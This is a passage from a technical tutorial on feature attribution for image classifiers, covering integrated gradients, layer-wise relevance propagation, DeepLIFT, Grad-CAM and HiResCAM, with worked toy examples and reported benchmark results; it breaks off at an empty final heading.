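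The credit within a patch can be divided in more than one way. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the Shapley-Shubik method, which switches features one at a time from the baseline to their actual values and averages each feature's contribution over all orders. In the right patch, x3 and x4 get 2 and −1 if x3 is switched first, and 1 and 0 if x4 is switched first. The averages are 1.5 and −0.5, while integrated gradients gives 2 and −1. Both pairs add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two values. With the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while Shapley-Shubik gives half to each. They call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

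A pixel's score also depends on other pixels. If x2 is 0 instead of 1, the left term still reaches 1, but the score of x1 doubles from 0.5 to 1. The score is also not a reliable measure of how much the output changes when only that pixel returns to the baseline. Setting x1 to zero does not change the output, although its score is 0.5, and setting x3 to zero lowers the output by 1, although its score is 2.

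Negative scores can also mislead. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the class. Suppose x3 records an object's brightness plus the room's lighting, and x4 records the lighting alone. The network subtracts x4 to remove the lighting from x3, so a score of −1 for x4 is faithful to what the network computes, but it would mislead a reader who takes every coloured pixel as part of the object.

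### Other paths

Integrating the gradient along any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives complete scores, by the same proof as for the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues favor the straight line, arguing that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. They acknowledge that methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley-Shubik, can also do this.

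The choice matters because the scores depend on how the network responds all along the path. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, demonstrate this with a function of two variables that has a single bump. They moved the bump around a circle and recorded the scores at a fixed input some distance away. When the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the input, the scores changed substantially, even though the function near the input had not changed. In a ResNet-50, they also found that most of the attribution from integrated gradients accumulates early on the path, where the images are still far from the input, so the map for a picture of a cat may largely reflect how the network responds to very faint versions of that picture.

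Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, had already changed the path to reveal the least important pixels first. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, order it by visual structure instead. They treat the difference between input and baseline as a matrix for each colour channel and apply singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple patterns and gives each a strength σ. The strong patterns tend to hold the coarse layout of a photograph, the weak ones its fine texture and noise. The straight line brings in all of them at the same rate. In the spectral method, pattern i begins to appear at

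sᵢ = (1 − ω) · (1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is complete at sᵢ + ω, where σ₁ is the greatest strength and ω = 0.4. The strongest pattern grows from α = 0 to 0.4, one half as strong from 0.3 to 0.7, and the weakest from about 0.6 to 1.

Kim and colleagues measured the gain as the insertion score minus the deletion score, which track the network's confidence as pixels are added or removed in order of their attribution scores. With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, this difference rose from 0.159 for standard integrated gradients to 0.342 for the spectral method, and computing time rose by about 16%. An older method, whose path gradually sharpens a blurred picture, achieved much of the same gain, reaching 0.312. With a ResNet-18 on pictures of pets, the older method scored higher than the spectral one, at 0.546 compared with 0.521. Kim and colleagues say that ordering the patterns well doesn't by itself make the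 attribution scores faithful.

Murphy and Shrestha's own method, Reveal-IG, replaces each picture on the path with a distribution of noisy pictures and follows the network's average output over it. At the start of the path, every colour value is Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The mean then moves to the actual value while the standard deviation shrinks to 0.25. One part of each pixel's score comes from the change in its mean and another from the change in its spread.

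On 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50, the insertion score minus the deletion score rose from 0.080 to 0.196 when pixels were ranked by the absolute value of their attributions, and from 0.076 to 0.234 when only positive attributions counted. Averaging over noise can't explain all of this improvement, because SmoothGrad also averages over noise and reached only 0.020 with positive attributions. The method takes about seven times as long to compute, at 1.1 seconds per picture against 0.165. Because some noise remains at the end of the path, the attributions add up to a change in average output, and only approximately to the change in the logit.

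Another of their tests bears more directly on what a score means. It measures how well the summed scores of random sets of pixels predict the change in the logit when those pixels are removed, with 1 being perfect agreement. Reveal-IG raised the result from 0.020 to 0.080, the best of the eight methods. Removing pixels produces unfamiliar pictures, which may explain part of the shortfall. Even so, 0.080 gives little reason to treat the summed scores of an arbitrary set of pixels as the effect of those pixels on the logit.

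Both methods can also give credit to a pixel that equals the baseline. On the spectral path, such a pixel may brighten and then darken again, because each pattern covers the whole picture. In Reveal-IG, the spread of the pixel's distribution changes even if its mean doesn't. Neither evaluation tests dark objects separately, so it is unclear how much this helps with the killer whale.

### The impossibility theorem

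The axioms used to justify integrated gradients also limit what anyone can infer from its scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) considers a user who must use the scores to decide between two claims about a network's behaviour, for instance whether or not raising a feature slightly would raise the output. It proves that the user can do no better than random guessing in the worst case if the attribution method is complete and linear and the class of models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

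The four-pixel example shows why. Define a function of x3 alone:

d = x3 − 2 · ReLU(x3 − 1)

The function d rises from 0 to 1 as x3 goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at x3 = 2. With a baseline of zero, d has the same value at the baseline and at the input, so integrated gradients gives x3 a score of zero for d. The other pixels also get zero because d doesn't depend on them. By linearity, the network f + 2d has the same scores as f, (0.5, 0.5, 2, −1). But near the input, raising x3 by 0.1 raises f by 0.1 and lowers f + 2d by 0.1. The score of 2 for x3 is compatible with either response, and adding larger multiples of d can make the difference between the responses arbitrarily large.

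The plain gradient gives the correct answer to this question, but only for changes too small to switch a ReLU on or off. Its value for x3 is 1 in one network and −1 in the other.

Defenders of attribution can fairly reply that integrated gradients is meant to explain the difference from a baseline, on which f and f + 2d agree, and not to describe small changes. But this defense gives up a common use of the maps, which is to predict what the network would do if part of the picture were slightly different.

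They can also point out that the theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that misleading networks exist within the class, but not how often training produces them. A narrower class, such as networks whose output rises steadily along the path, might allow better inferences. But someone would have to show that trained classifiers belong to it, and the early build-up of attribution that Murphy and Shrestha measured gives some reason to doubt that they do.

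A method can also escape the theorem by giving up one of its assumptions, though this isn't evidence that the method works. In guided integrated gradients, the path depends on the network's own gradients, so the method isn't linear in general and the theorem doesn't cover it. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness and sensitivity as overly restrictive. It first defines attributions for indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside, then uses them to build the attributions for larger models.

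Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, to learn whether a slightly brighter x3 would raise the output, one can brighten x3 and check the output. This works well when one already has a specific question, but with 50,176 pixels and no idea where to begin, an attribution map may still be a quick way to find a region worth testing, such as the litter box beside the cat.

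## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated gradients gives the left patch of the four-pixel example its share, but it has to run the network on many pictures between the baseline and the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs it only on the input picture. LRP divides the logit among the units of the last hidden layer, divides each unit's share among the units below it, and continues down to the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and called the shares relevance.

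### From the logit to the pixels

Let zⱼ be the sum, including the bias bⱼ, that unit j passes to its ReLU. The part of zⱼ that comes from input i, with activation xᵢ and weight wᵢⱼ, is zᵢⱼ = xᵢ · wᵢⱼ. At the top of the network, the chosen logit has a relevance equal to its own value, and the other logits have none. The basic rule then sends from unit j to its input i the amount

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

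A unit usually feeds several units in the layer above. Its relevance Rᵢ is the sum of the amounts it receives from them, and the method then divides Rᵢ in the same way among the units in the layer below.

In the four-pixel example, the logit is the sum of three contributions: the bias of 1, −1 times the activation of the left hidden unit ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and the activation of the right hidden unit ReLU(x3 − x4). At the input (1, 1, 2, 1), these are 1, 0 and 1, so the logit is 2. The left hidden unit receives a relevance of (0/2) · 2 = 0 and the right one receives (1/2) · 2 = 1. In the right unit, x3 contributes 2 and x4 contributes −1, which sum to 1, so x3 receives a relevance of 2 and x4 receives −1. The scores for the four pixels are (0, 0, 2, −1).

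They add up to 1, and the output bias has absorbed the other 1. In a network without biases, the relevance in every layer would add up to the logit, a property that Bach and colleagues call conservation. It is completeness applied to each layer in turn. With a bias, unit j passes on

Σᵢ R(i←j) = Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

A bias can also add relevance. If a unit's inputs contribute 3 in total and its bias is −1, then zⱼ = 2 and the unit passes on 1.5 times the relevance it received.

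### Four rules

Bach and colleagues define LRP by its constraints and leave the exact division open, so several rules qualify. The basic rule has a practical weakness when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 1 and −0.99, then zⱼ is 0.01, and the inputs receive 100 and −99 times the unit's relevance. The epsilon rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

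R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The added ε absorbs some relevance, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

The positive-only rule ignores negative contributions. With a superscript plus for the positive part of a number, it is

R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ⁺ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ + bⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

The gamma rule lies between the basic rule and the positive-only rule. It keeps the negative weights but enlarges the positive ones:

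R(i←j) = xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / (Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) + bⱼ + γbⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule, provided that the activations are not negative. On the four-pixel input the rules give these scores:

| Rule | Scores | Sum | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0, 2, −1) | 1 | 1 by the output bias |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (0, 0, 0.67, −0.33) | 0.33 | 0.67 by the output bias, 1 by ε |
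| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0, 0, 1.33, −0.33) | 1 | 1 by the output bias |
| Positive-only | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 by the output bias |

None of the rules assigns any relevance to the left patch. Each rule divides relevance in proportion to activations, and the left hidden unit has an activation of zero because its patch is saturated. The patch raises the output by switching that unit off, and a method that uses only the active units for a single picture cannot capture this effect.

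The positive-only rule is also a special case of the alpha-beta rule, which divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. In the common modern notation, the alpha-beta rule multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts β times the negative shares, with α − β = 1. The positive-only rule has α = 1 and β = 0.

### When the basic rule is gradient times input

The basic rule gives the four-pixel input the same scores as gradient times input does. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that the two methods give the same scores for every network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, as long as ε is negligible.

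The proof works down from the output. Suppose the relevance of unit j is its activation xⱼ times some coefficient cⱼ. The basic rule then sends to input i

R(i←j) = xᵢ · wᵢⱼ · (xⱼ/zⱼ) · cⱼ

which is again the activation xᵢ times a coefficient. Backpropagation computes its derivatives by the same formula, except that it has the slope of the nonlinearity in place of the ratio xⱼ/zⱼ. For a ReLU, both are 1 when zⱼ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The coefficients are therefore derivatives all the way down, and the pixel scores are pixel values times derivatives.

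The two methods differ with other nonlinearities. For the hyperbolic tangent, the ratio is still sensible because it is the average slope between 0 and zⱼ. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so at zⱼ = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, although the slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that with sigmoids the epsilon rule concentrates its scores on a few features and gives no meaningful map.

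Bach and colleagues say LRP has an advantage over a Taylor expansion because it needs no point other than the input. In a ReLU network, however, the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input, so it has the same implicit baseline of zero, the same sensitivity to shifted pixel values and the same noise. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, conclude from this equivalence that LRP explanations contain the same information as gradient-based ones. That is true of the basic rule in ReLU networks, but the positive-only rule gives x4 a score of zero where gradient times input gives −1.

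### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017, redistributes differences from a reference picture. It first runs the network on both pictures and records every activation. The relevance at the top is the difference between the two logits. With a bar for values at the reference, the rescale rule is

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ − z̄ᵢⱼ) / (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ) · Rⱼ

A bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels and absorbs nothing.

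In the four-pixel example with a reference of zero, the logit rises from 0 to 2. The left hidden unit falls from 1 to 0 and has a weight of −1, so it contributes 1 to this rise. The right hidden unit rises from 0 to 1 and contributes the other 1. In the left patch, x1 and x2 each lower the hidden unit's sum by 1, so they share its relevance equally. The scores are (0.5, 0.5, 2, −1), the same as those of integrated gradients, and computing them takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

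The two methods don't always give the same attributions. DeepLIFT replaces the slope at each ReLU with its average slope between the reference and the input, and the product of these averages generally differs from the average of the product. For example, take the two functions used earlier to illustrate implementation invariance, ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2). At the input (3, 1) with a zero reference, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Both attributions sum to 1, but the extra ReLU in the second function changes how DeepLIFT divides the credit between the inputs.

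Ancona and colleagues measured how closely DeepLIFT matches integrated gradients in practice. They set random groups of features to zero and correlated the change in output with the groups' summed scores, using 100 groups of each size per input and about a thousand inputs per dataset. The two methods behaved so similarly on most tasks that Ancona and colleagues recommend DeepLIFT as a faster approximation. The exceptions are networks that multiply activations together. For ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2) at (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 2, but the rescale rule combined with the ordinary derivative of a product gives each feature a score of 2, for a total of 4. Attention layers also multiply input-dependent quantities and need their own rules.

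The reference has to be chosen, like the baseline for integrated gradients, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it among the hidden choices that papers should report. With (1, 1, 0, 0) as the reference, the left patch again gets zero. Averaging over several references, as the variant DeepSHAP does, causes other problems. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested DeepSHAP on a network whose weights they had set by hand to count pixels of certain colours. DeepSHAP found the right pixels, but it gave positive scores to some and negative scores to others of nearly the same colour and position.

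### Different rules at different depths

DeepLIFT addresses saturation, while the gamma and positive-only rules address noise. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues credit propagation methods with avoiding the erratic gradients of deep networks. The basic rule can't have this advantage in a ReLU network, because there it is itself a gradient method. The gamma and positive-only rules can have it because they weaken or remove negative contributions, which make the scores large and unstable when they nearly cancel the positive ones.

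How much to weaken negative contributions seems to depend on the network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. But much of the difference between classes lies in the negative weights near the output, so ignoring those weights makes the maps for different classes similar.

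Practitioners therefore keep the signs of contributions near the output and weaken the negative contributions further down. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) studies a composite of this kind. It uses the basic or epsilon rule in the final dense layers, where every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. A medical application, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, follows the same pattern with ε = 1. For VGG-16, Binder and colleagues use the basic rule in the dense layers and the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, with γ falling from 1.0 to 0.01 over the layers. The first layer has a special rule for inputs with a fixed range, because preprocessed pixel values, unlike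 ReLU activations, can be negative.

These recipes are reasonably motivated, but they leave users with many settings to choose. Two LRP maps of the same prediction may differ only because their makers chose different rules.

### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain mathematically why positive-only maps depend so little on the class. A propagation rule multiplies the relevance of one layer by a matrix to get the relevance of the layer below, so the pixel scores come from a product of matrices, one per layer. Under the positive-only rule, these matrices have no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that such a product approaches a rank-one matrix if the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal.

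A rank-one matrix can be written as c · gᵀ, where c and g are fixed vectors. It turns any relevance vector v into (g · v) · c, which is the map c multiplied by a number. Users usually rescale a map before viewing it, which removes the number's magnitude. The displayed map is therefore the same up to its sign, whatever the upper layers computed.

Suppose a network has two units per layer, and each unit passes 0.6 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 0.4 to the other. If all the relevance starts at the left unit, the layers below hold (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). Starting at the right unit reverses these values, so after three layers the scores barely depend on where the relevance began. If each unit instead passes 2 times its relevance to the unit below it and −1 times to the other, the total is still conserved. Relevance starting at the left unit becomes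 (2, −1) and then (5, −4), so the starting point stays easy to recognise. But the scores grow in magnitude while their sum remains 1, which is the noise that the positive-only rule was meant to remove.

To measure this convergence, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a high layer with two random vectors, propagated both down, and computed the cosine similarity of the results. A value of 1 means the two results point in the same direction. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network on 200 images each. Apart from the basic rule and DeepLIFT, the modified rules all reached at least 0.99, although α = 5, β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The positive-only rule exceeded 0.999999 even in the small network. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, even though its matrices contain negative entries. Larger values of α and β avoided convergence but produced noisy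 maps.

As a result, for a picture of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the positive-only maps for the two classes in VGG-16 are almost indistinguishable, so users can't tell from them which animal supported which class. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already reported that LRP maps don't discriminate between classes, and proposed subtracting a map for the other classes. According to Sixt and colleagues, the subtraction does not prevent the convergence.

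DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because a negative weight can turn positive relevance into negative relevance and back. When Sixt and colleagues removed these sign changes, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that their absence causes the convergence. A later paper, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), argues that the maps produced by modified rules represent the input information that a decision uses, rather than scores of the inputs. If so, reading them as contributions to the logit is a mistake.

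### The defence of mixed rules

The theorem requires every matrix to be non-negative, so it does not cover the composites, which keep negative entries in the dense layers. Defenders of LRP can also argue that few people would now apply the positive-only rule to a whole network. Sixt and colleagues tested a composite that uses the basic rule in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule below them. On VGG-16, which has three dense layers, randomizing the weights of the upper layers changed the maps, but mostly by scaling them locally. The dense layers could strengthen or weaken a region but could not select other details within it. On ResNet-50, which has a single dense layer, the composite still converged.

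A convolution with a 1-by-1 kernel never mixes positions, so the directions converge separately at each position and the upper layers still determine how much relevance each position receives. Wider kernels mix neighbouring positions, and on a 7-by-7 grid a few successive 3-by-3 convolutions mix positions across most of the grid. A mixed-rule map of VGG-16 may therefore indicate which region supported the class, while its fine detail mainly reflects the lower layers.

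Binder and colleagues dispute that a stable map is a sign of failure, though they don't discuss the theorem in their main text. They randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, where a skip connection carries the layer's input past it. The logits for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar, and the LRP map did. Most of the relevance flowed through the skip connection and didn't change much, although the relevance that flowed through the randomized weights changed a great deal.

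The point about randomization is fair, but it doesn't apply to the test with the cat and the spaniel, where the network keeps its trained weights and only the class changes. Several LRP variants did well in the blurring test of Binder and colleagues, but this doesn't show that their maps depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues note that ImageNet pictures mostly show a single class of object, and that on such a picture a map of generally strong features may do well without depending on the class. They accept that such a map can be enough for some applications, like finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and no competing evidence is present.

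The composites that Sixt and colleagues tested used the alpha-beta rule. With a small γ, the gamma rule leaves negative contributions nearly intact, so their result does not necessarily extend to the recipe of Binder and colleagues. To check whether a recipe converges on a given network, a user can compute maps for two classes and compare them.

### Conservation and location

LRP scores every pixel by passing relevance back along the network's connections only. A pixel outside the receptive field of every unit that carries relevance gets a score of zero. Like the gradient, relevance follows the connections back to the pixels that fed those units, even if the layers shift the image.

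In ResNet-50, the first steps of the basic rule reproduce the 49 shares of the logit, and the remaining steps spread each share over its receptive field. Every receptive field covers the whole image, so the sum rule does not limit where a share can end up. A pixel's score also depends on other pixels through the activations and the denominators.

Conservation fixes only the total of the relevance scores. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the right patch of the four-pixel example, this rule would give x3 and x4 the scores 0.67 and 0.33. The basic rule gives 2 and −1, and the positive-only rule gives 1 and 0. All three pairs add up to 1, but x4 is weak evidence for the class under the first rule, evidence against it under the second, and irrelevant under the third.

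Relevance scores can have the correct total but the wrong location. Leaving the bias out of the denominator of the positive-only rule prevents any loss of relevance, but the right hidden unit then receives the full logit, and the scores are (0, 0, 2, 0). They add up to the output of 2, but the left patch, which supplies half of it, has a score of zero. Bach and colleagues mention another repair, dividing the bias's relevance among the unit's inputs. If each input gets an equal part, the basic rule gives (0.25, 0.25, 3, −1.5). The sum is again 2, but the left patch gets 0.5 and the right patch gets 1.5, although each contributes 1. In both cases the bias's relevance belongs to the left patch, but the conservation law does not require assigning it there.

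An early experiment by Bach and colleagues shows that the width of a classifier's features limits the spatial precision of a relevance map, even one with a score for every pixel. They trained an older type of classifier, which counts local image features, to detect polygons among circles. Pixels near polygons received positive scores and those near circles weakly negative ones, although the training labels did not include positions. But blank pixels just outside a shape received scores of the same sign as the shape, because the larger features were 36 pixels wide and one centred on the background could still contain an edge of the shape.

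## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs a rule for every layer between the output and the pixels, and the map depends on which rules the user picks. Class activation mapping (CAM) avoids these choices by stopping at the last convolutional layer. In networks that end in global average pooling and a linear classifier, such as ResNet-50, the class logit is the sum of contributions from the n positions in that layer's grid, and CAM maps these contributions. Position p contributes (1/n) · Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(p), where fₖ(p) is the activation of channel k at p and wₖ is the channel's weight for the class. Zhou and colleagues call the array of these contributions, without the constant factor 1/n, a class activation map.

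For example, a grid with two positions, left and right, might have activations (3, 1) in one channel and (0, 2) in a second. The class "cat" has weights 2 and −1 for these channels. The channel averages are 2 and 1, so the logit is 2·2 − 1·1 = 3. The left position's share of the logit is (2·3 − 1·0)/2 = 3 and the right position's share is (2·1 − 1·2)/2 = 0, which also sum to 3. The class "dog" has weights −1 and 2, so the same activations give it shares of (−1.5, 1.5) and a logit of 0.

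The map takes one forward pass. Its implicit baseline is a grid of zero activations, which may not correspond to any picture.

AlexNet and VGG end in dense layers, so Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with global average pooling and trained the networks further. VGG's top-1 classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% after the changes. They also removed GoogLeNet's last layers to get a 14 by 14 grid instead of a 7 by 7 one. The shortened GoogLeNet classified less accurately than the original but located objects better, with a top-5 localization error of 43.0% against 49.3%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to the finer grid. On the challenge's test set, the shortened network's localization error was 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for the gradient-based boxes of Simonyan and colleagues.

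### What rescaling removes

To display a class activation map, people usually set its negative values to zero, divide the rest by the largest value and enlarge the result. In the example, the cat map becomes (1, 0) and the dog map (0, 1). The two classes now look equally well supported, although their logits are 3 and 0. *CAPE* (2024), which reformulates CAM in terms of probabilities, notes that normalized maps are not comparable across classes.

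Kim, Choe and colleagues, in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, add that the displayed map can change when the prediction does not. If a network adds 1 to every share of every class, all logits rise equally and the softmax returns the same probabilities. But the cat map changes from (3, 0) to (4, 1), which rescales to (1, 0.25), so the right side is now displayed at a quarter of the maximum instead of zero. Subtracting the smallest value before rescaling removes this change, but it also displays the smallest share as zero, however large it is.

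### Grad-CAM

CAM needs a single weight between each channel and the class, and a network with dense layers has no such weight. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the average gradient of the logit S over the channel's positions instead:

αₖ = (1/n) · Σₚ ∂S/∂fₖ(p)

L(p) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · fₖ(p) )

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass, and it doesn't require retraining the network. It also works on networks that write captions or answer questions about a picture, because any differentiable output can replace the class score S.

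Selvaraju and colleagues apply the final ReLU to keep only evidence in favour of the class. They expect negative positions to belong to other classes, and found that without the ReLU the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less well. The ReLU also breaks completeness, because the negative shares no longer offset the positive ones.

In a network with global average pooling over n positions, the derivative of the class logit with respect to channel k is wₖ/n at every position, where wₖ is the channel's weight for that class. The average of these derivatives is also wₖ/n, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map divided by n, with negative values removed. For VGG-16 with its dense layers intact, the Grad-CAM map has 14 by 14 values, and bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image. Bounding boxes derived from this map had a top-1 localization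 error of 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for CAM on the retrained VGG. The top-5 error was 46.4% for Grad-CAM and 45.1% for CAM.

To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map and call the product Guided Grad-CAM. It can show the stripes of a tiger cat. This detail comes from guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. Sharp stripes in the map are therefore poor evidence that the network used the cat's stripes.

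### The averaging error

When the later layers treat positions differently, averaging the gradients can assign credit to the wrong position. Suppose one channel has activations (1, 1) and the classifier uses only the left position, with weights (1, 0). The logit is 1, and all of it comes from the left. The gradients are (1, 0), their average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives (0.5, 0.5). Half the credit goes to a position the classifier does not use, although the scores still add up to the logit.

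Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose to skip the averaging and multiply each activation by its own gradient:

H(p) = Σₖ ∂S/∂fₖ(p) · fₖ(p)

This is gradient times input, applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. In the example it gives (1, 0). The table also includes a case where the right position counts against the class, and another where the values from the four-pixel example form a single channel with four positions.

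| Activations | Gradients | Logit | Grad-CAM before the ReLU | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 4) | (3, −1) | −1 | (1, 4) | (3, −4) |
| (1, 1, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, −1) |

In the second row, Grad-CAM gives its highest score to the position that lowers the logit. Within one channel, the method can only keep the pattern of the activations or invert it, and it keeps the pattern here because the average gradient is positive. In the third row, the positive and negative gradients cancel, so the map is zero everywhere.

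Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks with a single dense layer after the last convolutional layer. In such a network, the gradients are the dense layer's weights, so the scores are the products that the network adds up, and they sum to the logit minus the bias. They give no such guarantee for networks with several dense layers, where HiResCAM has the same weakness as gradient times input. In the third row, it assigns zero to the saturated left half, even though that half supplies half of the output.

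Many popular networks, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, end in global average pooling. In these networks, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the last convolutional layer once negative values are removed and the maps are rescaled. The error from Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients matters for networks like VGG, and when Grad-CAM is applied to earlier layers.

To see how far the maps differ, Draelos and Carin trained pooling-free versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They report that Grad-CAM's distance from the locations used by the model was never zero, while HiResCAM's was always zero. HiResCAM's result follows from the proof, so the comparison measures the distance between the two methods' maps. In the ResNet, this distance averaged 3.03 for aeroplanes and 0.63 for sofas.

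Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers more often called the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM. In the ResNet, Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1%. Grad-CAM's maps were therefore more plausible here despite being less faithful, and ranking the two methods by localization score would have put Grad-CAM first.

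### A region the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network whose output cannot depend on a certain region of the image, so any positive score there is wrong. They removed the last max-pooling layer of VGG-16 to keep a final grid of 14 by 14 positions, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the first dense layer. Only the top five rows of the grid can affect the output. The receptive fields of units in those rows extend downwards, so the region of the image that cannot affect the output is smaller than nine fourteenths of it. This region covers the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area.

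The masked network reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0% on ImageNet, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask, so it is a reasonably realistic classifier. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two datasets of images, each with one object in the visible part and another in the unseen part. STACK-MIX combines two ImageNet images with the same label, and STACK-GEN uses a generative model to produce scenes with two objects.

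*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, presented at IJCAI in 2025, gives results for Grad-CAM and seven variants. The measure is the Euclidean norm of the scores in the unseen region, as a percentage of the norm of the whole map.

| Method | Weight of each channel | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
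| XGrad-CAM | Gradients averaged in proportion to activations | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Output when the channel masks the picture | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in output without the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights optimized for each picture | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern of the activations, ignoring the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

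Because the measure compares norms, a score of 22.7 means that the unseen region contains about 5% of the total of the squared attribution values, not 22.7% of the attribution. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49. Grad-CAM favours the visible part more than such a uniform map does, but Eigen-CAM does not.

The seven methods that fail all multiply each feature map by a single number, so a channel that matters at the top of the map also brings in its activations at the bottom. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM try to estimate each channel's importance better than the gradient does, but a better estimate doesn't fix this problem. HiResCAM avoids it because the gradient is zero wherever the dense layer has zero weights. This is true even though the network has three dense layers and falls outside Draelos and Carin's proof. HiResCAM cannot assign attribution to positions that the later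 layers don't use, but it may still divide attribution wrongly among the positions they do use.

Newer variants still give each feature map a single weight. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) selects and weights channels separately for each picture, then sums the weighted maps, smooths the result with a narrow Gaussian and enlarges it. Because it still multiplies each whole map by one number, the same failure would be possible.

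The experiment refutes the claim that a region highlighted by these seven methods must have influenced the output, since one counterexample network is enough. The size of the scores may not carry over to classifiers used in practice, because the network was blocked from seeing a quarter of the image and an object of the same class in the unseen part is a hard case for these methods. An ordinary VGG reads every row, and the experiment doesn't measure how much averaging distorts its maps.

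### The result for random weights

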